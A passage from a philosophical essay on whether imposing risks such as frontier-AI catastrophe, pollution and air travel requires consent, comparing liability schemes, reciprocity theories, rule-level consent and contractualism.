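Trout (2024) raises four objections. The scheme would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might be unconstitutional. Courts might struggle to identify smaller harms associated with the catastrophic risk. Their estimates of that risk would be erratic, and companies might respond by hiring better lawyers instead of making safer systems. Weil grants that American courts usually require malice or recklessness and dislike awards that are a high multiple of the actual loss, which in his example is a multiple of 200. He fairly replies to the objection about estimates that regulators have to guess at the same risks, and must do so before a failure has revealed what is wrong with a system.

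The harder problem is that a catastrophe may come without a smaller harm to sue over. Weil accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his scheme would not work for such risks. Even when smaller harms do occur, the scheme is harder to apply if they are uncommon. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes the aim as making companies expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. If only one in ten deployments like the clinical trial ended in a lawsuit, the $2 billion award would have to be $20 billion. If one in a hundred did, it would have to be $200 billion, and an award that large for a near miss could bankrupt many companies.

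The scheme might also encourage companies to prevent small, embarrassing failures without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil acknowledges this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and would therefore base the damages heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk.

Trout (2024) instead proposes charging developers a fee each time they train a large model. A government would set the fee by surveying experts about the chance of disaster, using rewards designed to encourage honest answers, and would spend the money on safety research. The fee would depend on the experts' estimates rather than on a warning. In the later article, Trout also doubts that inability to pay is the main problem, and asks whether the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

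Either scheme might make companies more careful, as intended, but neither compensates the people at risk. In Weil's example, a hundred trial participants share $2 billion, while everyone the catastrophe might have killed receives nothing. A person who objected to the risk would also have no more say than before.

### Paying for extinction

Any compensation for human extinction would have to come beforehand, because afterwards there would be no courts, companies or heirs. Governments often pay when private insurers cannot, but Trout (2024) points out that governments could not pay for extinction either.

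Under the usual formula, at $10 million per statistical life, compensation for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would be $10 per person, or $80 billion for the world's 8 billion people. For a 1 percent risk, it would be $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion, roughly seven times what the world economy produces in a year. A developer could not pay $800 trillion. Even if it could pay $80 billion, it would still be imposing the risk on everyone who would rather have refused the $10.

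The formula also omits some of what extinction would destroy. Someone who takes $100 to live beside a factory can leave the money to her children, who will probably outlive her even if the factory kills her, but extinction would kill the children too. The price also covers only people alive now, although the loss would include all the generations that might have followed. Calabresi and Melamed thought that danger to future generations, who would be powerless to reverse it, could be a reason to make a right against pollution inalienable. If the same reason applies to extinction, imposing the risk might be impermissible even if all 8 billion people took the money.

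## Can sharing risks and benefits make consent unnecessary?

Drivers endanger one another every day without paying compensation in advance. Few of them feel wronged, because each imposes roughly the same risk on the others as they impose on her. Reciprocity is the condition that people exposed to a risk may impose comparable risks in return, or share fairly in the benefits of the practice. If meeting this condition is enough to justify a risk, the people exposed to it do not have to consent. A driver who objects to other people's cars may struggle to explain why she keeps using her own, but the others would not need her permission to drive.

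### Risks that cancel out

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the American legal scholar George Fletcher made reciprocity the basis of a theory of tort law, which determines who must pay for injuries. He argued that victims have a right to compensation when they are injured by a risk "greater in degree and different in order" from those they impose on the injurer. A plane endangers the people in the houses below, who pose no comparable danger to planes, so its owner must pay if it crashes on them. Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so neither owner owes the other for a collision unless someone was careless.

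Fletcher uses the idea to explain some old cases. In one, a captain kept his ship tied to another man's dock during a two-day storm. The court agreed he was right to stay, but still awarded the dock's owner $500 for the damage. If two sailors had tied their ships to the same buoy, each would have put the other's ship at risk, and Fletcher thinks neither would have owed anything.

Making people pay for reciprocal risks would achieve little. Suppose each driver in a town has the same chance of causing a $50,000 injury as of suffering one. If drivers had to pay for the injuries they caused, each would still have the same chance of losing $50,000, but as a defendant instead of a victim, and some would also have to pay lawyers.

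Fletcher bases this on a principle of equal security, modelled on the political philosopher John Rawls's first principle of justice. Everyone has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. Someone who gets less than an equal share can claim damages if the risky activity injures her, but she cannot stop it, because Fletcher accepts that society's interests may often require an unequal distribution of risk. His theory therefore gives nobody a veto, even over risks that are not reciprocal.

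He also describes people who take part in a risky activity as waiving some of their security, which sounds like a kind of consent. This is unconvincing. A woman may drive only because her town has no buses, and she might gladly give up her car if everyone else did the same, so her driving doesn't show that she has accepted the danger from other cars. It does make it harder for her to complain that other drivers wrong her by doing what she does, but that is because of fairness, not because she gave permission.

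Risks that people impose equally on one another can also be pointless. Hurd (2003) observes in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law* that speeding on California freeways may be so common that the drivers all impose similar risks on one another. On Fletcher's theory, they would owe one another nothing, even if the speeding did more harm than good. Similarly, people with small cars could restore reciprocity with the owners of large ones by buying large cars themselves, and everyone might end up less safe.

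### Comparing a pit bull with a pond

Hurd argues that Fletcher's theory doesn't work. A principle of equal security seems to require adding up every risk that two neighbours impose on each other. Suppose one owns a pit bull and the other keeps only goldfish. The goldfish owner may also have a tractor that can roll, a pond that can flood and a store of poison, and these risks must be counted too in deciding whether the pit bull's owner imposes an unequal risk on her.

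If we compare only risks of the same kind, we have to decide what the kinds are. Fletcher raised this difficulty himself: he thought one person's dog might offset another's cat, but was less sure about a car and a bicycle, or about baseball in the street and quail hunting in the woods. Hurd thinks there is no principled way to decide. An ocelot that pounces from high places and a safe hanging over the pavement both create "risks from above", but so do golfers and people who keep pigeons.

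One could instead compare the size of the risks, perhaps by the chance of death each adds in a year. Hurd would reply that the answer still depends on classification, since the figures for rottweilers, for dogs and for animals in general give different estimates for the same dog. This is true, but it is a problem for almost any view about risk. A neighbour deciding whether to consent to the dog would need such an estimate too. More strangely, comparing risks by size might require anyone with a dangerous tractor to put up with a dangerous dog next door, even if the dog was no use to anybody.

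Hurd also denies that a risk harms or wrongs anyone if it never leads to injury and the person never learns of it. If unequal security were itself the wrong, she argues, the law should tax risks instead of awarding damages for injuries, and owners of large cars would have to pay drivers of small ones whether or not they crashed. Anyone who thinks A wronged the sleeping B by aiming at him and pulling the trigger on an empty chamber will reject Hurd's first claim, though Hurd could still call A culpable. The tax is also less absurd given that car insurers already charge young men with speeding records more. But Hurd is right that extending such a scheme to unlit staircases and dead trees would make it very hard to administer.

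In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Slavny (2024) finds no compelling moral reason to base liability on nonreciprocity. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits. Fletcher had deliberately left the usefulness of an activity out of the comparison. But it seems to matter whether the people living under a flight path ever fly, even if they can't endanger the planes.

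### Hansson's five rules

Benefits are central to Hansson's version of reciprocity. He starts from the right not to be exposed to risk and asks what overrides it. He proposes a rule, finds a case where it gives the wrong result, and revises the rule.

His first rule is the collectivist principle, which lets the Swedish factory endanger its neighbours for other people's gain. His second is the individualist principle, which permits a risk only if the benefit to the exposed person outweighs it. A resident who gains nothing from strangers' cars could therefore stop them.

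The third rule also allows a risk if several people share it and the arrangement's benefit to each of them outweighs the risk. The strangers may then drive if the resident may drive too, provided that the benefit to her of being able to drive outweighs the danger from their cars. This is similar to Fletcher's reciprocity, but it would not allow everyone in a town to speed if that made everyone worse off.

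Under the third rule, Hansson says, people can exchange "apples for apples, but not apples for pears". Suppose that a factory near your home makes a product you never use, and its emissions slightly endanger your health. A distant factory makes something you do use, and its different emissions endanger a man who uses the product made near you. The third rule forbids this exchange because you and he face different risks, even if you both gain. If each factory does 2 units of harm to its neighbour and each product is worth 5 to its user, you are each 3 units better off than if both factories closed. The fourth rule permits such exchanges, and much longer chains of them, because it allows any risk that is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

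But a system can benefit everyone and still be unjust. Hansson imagines a workforce divided into a protected higher class and a lower class that does the dangerous jobs and is only marginally better off than it would be outside society. The fourth rule allows this because both classes benefit. The fifth rule, Hansson's preliminary proposal, also requires the system to be equitable, so that each person exposed to risk receives a fair share of the advantages.

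Under the fifth rule, a factory's owner must give sufficient reasons for exposing a particular person, whom Hansson calls Ms. Smith, to risk. If the reasons are sufficient, the factory may operate whether or not Ms. Smith agrees.

### Better off than what?

Whether a system works to someone's advantage depends on what we compare it with. In the two-class example, Hansson compares the workers' lives with life outside society. That is an easy test to pass, since a person living alone in the woods has no hospital or electricity. Companies could build one hazardous plant after another beside the same village, and the villagers might still be better off than if they lived alone in the woods.

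We could instead compare the villagers' lives with and without the latest plant. Suppose living in society is worth 100 units to a villager, and the latest plant reduces this by 5 and brings her nothing. The whole system still benefits her by 95, but the plant makes her worse off. If every activity had to benefit her separately, we would be back to the second rule, and she could stop strangers from driving through the village.

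The requirement of advantage therefore rules out very little on the first comparison and far too much on the second, so whether a risk is acceptable depends mostly on the requirement of equity. It might be more useful to compare the system with other practicable ways of running it. If the company could put the next plant somewhere else at little extra cost, the villagers would have a good complaint even if they were much better off than hermits. If every other site would endanger far more people, their complaint would be weaker.

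Past injustice can also make a comparison of risks and benefits misleading. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* argues that imposing risks is not fully fair if we calculate the expected risks and benefits against an unfair historical background. For example, if officials had denied a district decent schools and roads for decades, jobs at a hazardous plant could seem a great benefit to people there, while residents of a luckier district would see the same plant as a burden.

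Spreading risks fairly can also increase them. *What is a fair distribution of risk?* (2012) points out that the aim of reducing risks partly conflicts with the aim of distributing them fairly. Suppose one large plant exposes 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Replacing it with ten small plants in different towns would expose 10,000 people to a risk of 1 in 50,000 each. Each person would bear only a fifth of the risk that the original neighbours bore, but the expected number of deaths would rise from 0.1 to 0.2. Hansson's rule does not settle how many extra deaths a fairer distribution is worth.

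### Who judges whether a system is fair?

If Ms. Smith may decide whether her share is fair, she regains her veto. She could use it just by saying that the system is inequitable, and a holdout who wanted more money could do the same. If other people decide, she may have to bear a risk on terms she sincerely considers unjust.

A right to contest the decision would give her some power short of a veto. She could demand the company's reasons, challenge its figures and have an impartial body rule on her complaint, much as a convicted person can appeal but can't overturn the verdict alone. But this right could become a veto if the plant can't be built until every complaint has been heard. In a town of 10,000 people, giving each resident a one-day hearing would take more than 27 years. The town could hear similar complaints together, or let the plant run in the meantime, but then someone whose complaint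 turned out to be right would already have been exposed to the risk.

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) offers a method for identifying complaints people might have about a risk. It uses a three-party model that distinguishes those who are exposed to the risk, those who benefit from it and those who make the decision. One person can have more than one of these roles. The analyst assigns the roles, looks for ethically troubling combinations, and then considers questions such as whether the risk is worthwhile for each individual and how the risks and benefits are distributed.

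A motorist who votes on her town's speed limits benefits, decides and is exposed to the risk, all to some extent. A chemical plant owner who lives far upwind benefits and decides without being exposed. A repairman whose managers order him into the machine room is exposed without deciding, and he may gain nothing but his wages. The model also identifies complaints that are not about shares of the benefits. A plant's neighbours might receive generous payments and still object that the owner alone decides how often to inspect the valves. But the model does not determine how serious such a complaint must be before the plant has to close.

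The legal theorist Gregory Keating partly answers the question of whose valuation should count. According to a review of his work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, he thinks negligence law values people's interests objectively instead of deferring to their preferences. It balances freedom against security but gives security more weight, because people need to be safe to act effectively. On this view, a rich recluse could not shut down the factories just because slightly dirty air horrifies him, but a real threat to his health would count heavily. This makes a veto much less likely, though courts, not the neighbours, would ultimately decide how much a danger matters.

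### People who don't want the benefits

Many people never drive. According to Fletcher, motoring as a whole imposes a nonreciprocal risk on pedestrians, which supports making motorists bear the cost of injuring them. Hansson's fourth and fifth rules allow us to count indirect benefits as well. Someone without a car still eats food that came by lorry and may one day need an ambulance. These benefits probably outweigh the danger for most non-drivers, but non-drivers may still get less than a fair share of the benefits, which would be a reason to give them pavements, buses and lower speed limits.

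People who reject the benefits altogether are a harder case. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer invented by the philosopher Rahul Kumar. Jeb lives under a busy flight path and gets nothing from air travel. Ten million people are in his position, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being hit by debris from a plane, so we should expect about ten of them to be injured. Jeb is hit and loses his left arm.

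Air travel may be part of a larger system that benefits Jeb, perhaps by bringing medicines to his local hospital, but suppose he would refuse those too. Counting benefits he has refused would be like charging him for a magazine he never ordered. But if we count only the benefits he wants, there may be no fair share large enough to make up for the risk. Jeb could then veto air travel, and in general the veto would belong to whoever wanted least from society.

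Passengers could at least share Jeb's loss. In *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, Keating argues that fairness as well as economics can justify making enterprises pay for the accidents they cause. According to *Rawls in Tort Theory*, he reasons that chance determines which of the people at risk gets hurt, and the injury is a huge blow to that person, so everyone who benefited from the risk should share the cost, even if another system would be more efficient. This goes further than Fletcher, who would leave the victim of an ordinary reciprocal risk to bear the loss alone.

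Endörfer assumes that $500,000 would fully compensate Jeb for losing an arm. Paying everyone at risk 50 cents in advance would cost the same on average, but Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb after the injury that he has already had his 50 cents. If 100 million passengers shared the cost of fully compensating ten victims, each would pay only five cents.

This might seem to let passengers buy the right to injure farmers. In *Reasonableness and Risk*, Keating (2025) argues that strict liability, which requires even careful people to pay, does not become a price system if we understand it as a "conditional wrong". Roughly, injuring Jeb wrongs him unless those responsible repair the harm. That is a fair answer to the objection, but full compensation only leaves Jeb no worse off, and Hansson's rule requires the system to work to his advantage. The rule would apparently still forbid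 the flights unless we count benefits that he doesn't want.

### Risks that a few people create

Reciprocity works best when many people impose similar risks on one another and the benefits are widespread, as with driving, keeping pets and heating homes. Someone who tries to veto these activities is usually demanding more safety from others than she gives them. Reciprocity also works reasonably well for factories that endanger different towns, if the residents all benefit from the wider economy and those living near the most dangerous factories get extra benefits.

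Sharing risks and benefits works much less well as a substitute for consent when a few people create a risk that everyone else has to bear. For example, the few hundred staff of a laboratory that experiments on a potential pandemic virus endanger billions of people who have no comparable way of endangering them. Giving every town such a laboratory would make the risks more equal, but it would also make everyone less safe. Fletcher's theory would classify the risk as nonreciprocal, but the remedy he offers is damages after the outbreak, which could not compensate the people who died.

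The laboratory's defenders could appeal to shared benefits instead. If its work led to a vaccine that everyone received, the research might benefit even people who had never heard of it enough to justify the risk to them, and Hansson's fifth rule could permit it. But people would face the danger immediately, while the vaccine might never arrive or might go first to countries that could pay for it. The staff and their funders would also decide how much risk to take and receive much of the credit and any profits. The same would be true of a company building an AI system that might escape human control.

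Other systems of risk-taking can become fairer as people complain about them. A town can build pavements after pedestrians have died, or build the next factory away from a village that already has three. If one accident could kill everyone, the risks and benefits would have to be shared fairly before anyone took the risk, because nobody would be left to correct the shares afterwards.

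## Can people consent to rules instead of to each risky act?

If people must agree on the terms of a risk before anyone takes it, they could try to cover many risks at once by agreeing on rules. Card players accept the rules before the deal, so a player who loses a hand can't complain that she didn't consent to losing it. On the two-level proposal, everyone must likewise consent to the rules about imposing risks, but an act that follows the rules needs no further consent. For example, a resident who had accepted the traffic laws could not then veto a particular car that was driven legally.

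### The costs of deciding together

The best-known version of this proposal comes from *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. They ask how many members of a group should have to agree before the group may act. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they answer from the standpoint of one self-interested person, who compares two kinds of cost.

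External costs are what she expects to lose through other people's decisions. They would be very high if any single resident could order the town to repair his street at everyone's expense. They fall as more people have to agree, and they reach zero when everyone must agree, because she would refuse anything that made her worse off.

Decision costs are the time and effort a person spends reaching agreement, plus the value of deals that never happen. They rise with the number of people who must agree, and very steeply near unanimity. Another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, gives the example of towns where the owners of 20 percent of the nearby property can block a change in how someone may use a plot of land. A stubborn owner has much less power under this rule than under unanimity, because she can't block the change alone and the neighbours she needs may prefer to take the compensation.

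If *K* people must agree, and *C*(*K*) and *D*(*K*) are the external and decision costs, a rational person wants the *K* that makes *C*(*K*) + *D*(*K*) as small as possible. As an illustration, here are some invented yearly costs for one resident of a town of 100:

| Residents who must agree | External costs | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | $240 | $40 | $280 |
| 80 | $40 | $90 | $130 |
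| 95 | $5 | $300 | $305 |
| 100 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Of these four rules, she should choose the one that requires 80 votes. She will lose $40 a year through decisions she opposed, but keeping a veto would cost her $1,000. Buchanan and Tullock see a bare majority as just one possible rule among many.

She may also prefer no collective decision. Suppose her neighbours' smoke costs her $200 a year if the town doesn't regulate it. She would welcome regulation if it required 80 votes, but she would rather put up with the smoke than have the threshold set at either 51 or 95.

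Her choice changes if other people's decisions could do her serious harm. If the external costs were a hundred times as large and the decision costs stayed the same, the 80-vote rule would cost her $4,090, the 95-vote rule $800 and unanimity $1,000. She should then insist on the 95-vote rule. If the external costs were a thousand times as large, the 95-vote rule would cost her $5,300 and unanimity still $1,000, so she should keep her veto. Buchanan and Tullock similarly conclude that a person who fears severe damage will accept only a rule close to unanimity. Their argument is therefore a good reason to give up a veto over toasters, but may be a reason to keep one over much graver dangers.

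### Wicksell's near-unanimity

Buchanan and Tullock developed an idea from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who was concerned with taxes instead of risks. *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule* (2009) explains that Wicksell argued in an 1896 essay that a unanimity rule would guarantee everyone benefits in proportion to what they paid. Filoso (2026) explains in *The Impossible Unanimity* that parliament would vote on each new expenditure only together with the taxes to pay for it. A harbour that mainly helped merchants might fail if everyone had to pay for it, but pass if the merchants paid most of the cost. A company could likewise propose a chemical plant together with its filters, inspections and payments to the neighbours.

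*Knut Wicksell* (Thomas, 2023) lists accidental parliamentary majorities and obstruction by a minority with veto power among the sources of political injustice that worried Wicksell. According to Filoso, Wicksell therefore settled for very large majorities, such as three-quarters or seven-eighths. In a parliament of 200, a seven-eighths rule would let a bill pass over the objections of 25 members. No single member could block a bill to get a better deal, but a small district that expected to receive all the dangerous plants couldn't block them either.

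Wicksell also thought that consent produces just taxes only if property is already justly distributed. Filoso points out that these two requirements conflict, because correcting an unjust distribution would make some rich people worse off, and they would veto it. The same conflict arises with risk. If one district already has three hazardous plants, its residents will want a rule that spreads the danger more evenly, but if the rule needs unanimous consent, residents of safer districts can block it and preserve the existing distribution of danger.

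### Why rules should be easier to agree on

Buchanan and Tullock expect people to agree on general rules more readily than on particular decisions, because nobody knows which side of the later decisions she will be on. A resident considering a speed limit may drive on some days and cross the road with a child on others. She can't write the rule to favour her own side, so she looks for one that would serve an average member of the town over a long series of cases. Buchanan and Tullock compare her to someone discussing the rules of a game before playing it. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, they conclude that everyone might consent to rules under which later decisions do not need everyone's consent.

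This argument is persuasive for traffic, where most people often alternate between imposing risk and bearing it. It is less persuasive where people can predict how a rule will affect them. Someone with severe asthma knows that almost any rule that permits more smoke will leave her worse off. If a rule puts hazardous plants where land is cheapest, people in the poorest district know that the plants will be built near them.

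Buchanan and Tullock accept a version of this limit. They say their theory has little relevance to a society with sharp divisions of class, race or religion if these divisions produce lasting coalitions and one coalition starts with a clear advantage. They add that coalitions will tend to be temporary as long as people can move between groups. But a person with asthma can't expect to move into the group with healthy lungs.

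### Who has agreed?

A group needs a rule for adopting its rules, another rule for adopting that one, and so on. Buchanan and Tullock stop this regress by assuming unanimity at the first, constitutional stage. This moves the veto from particular acts to the rules that govern them. If consent must be actual, one person who rejects the traffic laws can still prevent everyone else from driving.

Unanimous consent is more likely if people can veto rules instead of individual acts. A town that has almost no chance of approving twenty activities one by one needs to be unanimous only once if a single rule covers them all. But in a country with ten million adults who decided independently, each person's chance of refusing would have to be about one in 14 million for the rule to have an even chance of passing. Even if it passed, the country would later include immigrants and new adults who had never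 agreed to it.

No country has obtained this kind of consent to its traffic or pollution laws, and Buchanan's theory does not depend on any country having done so. Vanberg (2026), in *Political Economy with a Normative Purpose*, reports that Buchanan thought political arrangements get their legitimacy from voluntary agreement, and that even majority rule needs such agreement. But Buchanan judged existing rules by "conceptual agreement", meaning what people could agree to. This may be a good test of whether a rule is fair. T. M. Scanlon's contract theory uses a related test, which is whether anyone could reasonably reject the rule, but neither test gives the driver permission from a resident who has refused it.

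The two-level proposal therefore answers the veto problem only if we give up actual consent. If people must actually consent to the rules, any one of them can block the rules by refusing. If their consent is hypothetical, the people exposed to the risk have not given it.

### Would everyone choose the same rules?

Hypothetical consent has a further problem, because imagined people may disagree too. Hansson objects that we can't expect everyone in an imagined initial situation to use the same method of deciding under risk. If they used different methods, someone would have to show that they could still reach agreement, and he thinks nobody has. If they all used the same method, that method would settle the question and their agreement would add little.

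He cites the dispute between John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi. Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, status or talents. He argued that they would follow the maximin principle, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) approved of the veil, having used a similar device himself in the 1950s, but considered maximin irrational.

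In Harsanyi's example, you live in New York and can choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago. To take the Chicago job you must fly, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, you would compare death in a crash with a dull job and stay in New York, however unlikely the crash. Harsanyi says that someone who followed this principle could never cross a street or drive over a bridge. He recommends maximising expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. If death is worth 0 to you, the dull job 40 and the good job 100, and the chance of a crash is one in a million, Chicago is worth 99.9999 and New York 40.

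Maximin and expected utility can support different rules about risk. Suppose people behind the veil are deciding whether to permit driving. If the worst outcome with cars is death on the road and the worst without them is a long walk, maximin supports a ban, even if cars would kill only one person in a century. But some people would also die under a ban, because no ambulance could reach them. The worst outcomes might then be equally bad, and maximin alone would favour neither rule. Under expected utility, the choice would depend on how many people die under each rule and how much driving is worth to everyone else.

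Harsanyi's example is a little unfair to Rawls. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insists that maximin as a standard of distributive justice is "very different" from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and he offers reasons for the first that do not depend on the second. He could therefore cross the street without contradicting himself. But people behind the veil would still need a way to compare a rule that permits driving with one that forbids it.

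Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, treats maximin and expected utility as special cases of a wider theory, on which many attitudes to risk are reasonable. One of her examples compares a dull job worth 4 for certain with a risky start-up that offers a 20 percent chance of a life worth 1, a 50 percent chance of 4, a 29 percent chance of 6 and a 1 percent chance of 7. The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, so someone who maximises expected utility slightly prefers it.

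A more cautious person gives less weight to gains she might not get. She is sure of at least 1, has an 80 percent chance of 3 more, a 30 percent chance of a further 2, and a 1 percent chance of a final 1. If she squares each probability, the start-up is worth

1 + (0.8² × 3) + (0.3² × 2) + (0.01² × 1) ≈ 3.10,

and she keeps the dull job. A bolder person, who takes the square root of each probability, values the start-up at 4.88. If two sets of safety rules offered the same prospects as these two jobs, the three people would disagree about which to adopt, even though they agreed about every probability and about how good each life would be. Hiding their social positions would not remove this disagreement.

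Buchak argues that choice behind the veil of ignorance supports giving extra weight to the interests of the worse off, without ignoring everyone else's. Weithman replies in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* that her argument depends on the untenable assumption that people behind the veil should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

A veto behind the veil also gives cautious people a great deal of power. *On Measuring Welfare ‘Behind a Veil of Ignorance’* (2020) lets people with a wide range of attitudes to risk each veto the acceptance of a distribution of income, and from this derives maximin, which judges a distribution only by its lowest income. If each person may instead veto its rejection, the result is the geometric mean, which gives low incomes heavy weight but also counts the others. So the outcome depends on whether a veto blocks acceptance or rejection,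 as it does when real residents vote on a coal plant.

Even if Hansson's objection holds, people with different attitudes may still agree on some things. If life without any safety rules were worth only 2, all three people in the example would prefer either set of rules to none. But they would still have to choose between the two sets, and each could hold out for her favourite. So imagining their agreement does not tell us which rules they would choose.

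### Can people leave?

We might say that people accept a system's rules if they stay when they could leave, as a club member who dislikes the rules can resign. This is plausible only if leaving is fairly easy. Buchanan and Tullock admit that it is hard to withdraw from a "social contract", and for most of their analysis they assume that people must remain in the group. They note, though, that where several towns run the same service in different ways, the cost of moving limits how much a person can lose through one town's decisions.

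For example, if a new plant would do a resident $50,000 of harm over the years and moving would cost her $20,000, leaving would reduce her loss to $20,000. She would still bear that loss because of a decision she opposed, and she can't leave if she doesn't have the money. Moving also protects her from an explosion only if she learns about the danger beforehand. Staying is therefore better evidence that a resident accepts the risk if she knows about it and can afford to move.

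Leaving also requires somewhere safer to go. A resident can move away from a factory, but not from a worldwide pandemic or a nuclear war. When a danger reaches every country, we can't infer whether people accept it from their staying put.

### A risk that ends the series

Buchanan and Tullock's citizen accepts that she will sometimes lose because she expects to win at other times. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, they say that the "chain of separate choices" she anticipates makes this calculation possible. Suppose each decision under a rule has a 60 percent chance of gaining her $10 and a 40 percent chance of costing her $10. Over a hundred independent decisions, she gains $200 on average, and her chance of ending up worse off falls from 40 percent for a single decision to less than 2 percent.

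Fatal risks are already a problem for this reasoning, because a pedestrian who dies on the road cannot benefit from later decisions. She may still have had good reason to accept the traffic laws, if they made her life safer and better on the whole than the alternatives would have. Survivors can also compensate her family and lower the speed limit. A decision that kills everyone leaves no one to do either, and it also eliminates all the future gains that made the rule worth accepting.

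A rational person might still permit such a risk. If she maximises expected utility, she can evaluate a single gamble without others to balance it, and might accept a tiny chance of extinction for a large enough benefit. But she would accept it for that benefit, not because she had already agreed to rules for traffic and chimneys. Those rules were attractive because losses under them were limited or spread across many separate events.

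People who weigh Buchanan and Tullock's two costs when writing a constitution might set a different rule for risks of extinction. The external costs would be enormous, so a rational person would want something close to a veto, if everyone could safely do without the activity. But if the world needed a risky mission to deflect an asteroid, one refusal could kill everyone, and the cost of failing to agree would be as large as the cost of a bad decision.

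## Can the veto be limited to reasonable objections?

A unanimity rule gives everyone who objects the same veto, whether she fears for her child's life or only wants a better price. Under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, contractualism, only reasonable objections count. He argues that an act is wrong if it would break any set of rules for people's behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject.

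Endörfer explains two restrictions on reasonable rejections. First, an objection must be personal, which means it has to rest on what a principle would do to somebody in the objector's position. People can't add their objections together or object merely that the world would be a worse place. Second, an objection must be compared with other people's, so it is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden somebody else much more.

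In one of Scanlon's examples, an accident has left Jones under live equipment in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match. He is in severe pain but will suffer no permanent injury. Rescuers can interrupt the broadcast for twenty minutes to free him, or leave him for an hour until the match ends. Each viewer's objection to the interruption is much weaker than Jones's objection to an hour of severe pain. Since the viewers can't combine their objections, Scanlon concludes that the rescuers must help Jones now, even if hundreds of millions of people are watching.

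Jones's objection defeats everyone else's, as a veto would, but it does so because of his pain and not because he refuses. If he were sitting comfortably at home and simply hated football, the match would go on despite his refusal. Scanlon's test also uses the reasons that people in a given position normally have, so the rich recluse would have no veto either. Nor would a holdout, since she has little left to object to once a plant's owner has offered her more than enough to make up for the fumes.

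As with hypothetical consent, though, other people may conclude that a neighbour could not reasonably reject a risk she sincerely refuses.

### Before the flight or after the accident

Comparing objections is fairly simple when everyone knows what will happen. With a risk, we have to decide whether to compare people's prospects or their outcomes. Under ex ante contractualism, we compare prospects, so we discount an objection to a possible harm by the chance that the harm won't occur. Under ex post contractualism, we consider how people will end up and give the eventual victim's objection its full weight.

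Jeb, the Amish farmer in the earlier example, lost an arm to falling debris. About ten of the ten million people in his position will be hit, and the chance that nobody will be is about 1 in 22,000. Judged ex post, losing an arm is a far stronger objection than any passenger's objection to travelling more slowly. On this view, flying is therefore wrong, however many people want to fly. Ashford (2003) pressed this kind of difficulty in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism*, and it extends to many ordinary activities.

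Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, borrows the phrase "moral gridlock" for the result, in which virtually every action has someone who can reasonably veto it. This closely resembles Hansson's society of stalemates, except that nobody has to refuse. Even if everyone under the flight path welcomed the planes, a strict ex post theory would forbid them on behalf of whoever was going to lose an arm.

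If we judge objections ex ante, Jeb can object only to a one-in-a-million risk, which is no worse than risks most people accept every day. A passenger's objection to a ban is stronger, so flights are permissible. But Fried thinks this approach proves too little, because when people face similar risks and enjoy similar benefits, the rule that gives each person the best prospects usually also gives the best total outcome.

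In *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, Morgan-Knapp (2015) describes pollution that exposes a million people to a 1 in 500,000 risk of fatal cancer. Two of them will probably die, and either could object ex post. But if each person's expected benefits exceed the risk, nobody can reasonably object ex ante, and contractualism gives the same result as an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

The agreement can break down when some people expect to lose. Morgan-Knapp suspects that he would be worse off if companies drilled for shale gas near his home, since he would bear health risks and sell no drilling rights. He argues that he could reasonably reject the drilling, even if other people gained more than he lost. But nearly every industry makes somebody worse off, so the same reasoning would ban energy extraction. He sees that such a ban would make him worse off too, and considers judging whole systems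 of risk instead, as Hansson does.

The ban follows only if anyone who expects to lose from an activity may reject it. People under a flight path also expect to lose from air travel, but on Endörfer's account of the ex ante view they can't reject it, because a passenger would lose more from a ban. Comparing losses in this way removes their veto, but it also lets others impose small uncompensated losses on them.

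James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, presents the choice as a dilemma for contractualists. Ex post objections make most public policy hard to justify, but on a fully ex ante view it is unclear what contractualism adds to cost-benefit analysis. James favours the ex ante view. Scanlon originally took the ex post view, but Morgan-Knapp notes that he later conceded this might have been a mistake.

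### Three vaccines

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends the ex ante view with cases about vaccines. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) restates these cases to criticise the view. In each case, a virus will kill a million children unless they all receive one of three vaccines. The last column uses Rüger's illustrative scale, on which a life in full health is worth 10, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0.

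| Vaccine | What it does | Expected deaths | Expected value for each child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysing | Saves every child but paralyses one leg | 0 | 8 |
| Unreliable | Gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | 1,000 | 9.99 |
| Selective | Leaves 999,000 children healthy but cannot save 1,000 known children with a particular genotype | 1,000 | 0 for those 1,000, 10 for the rest |

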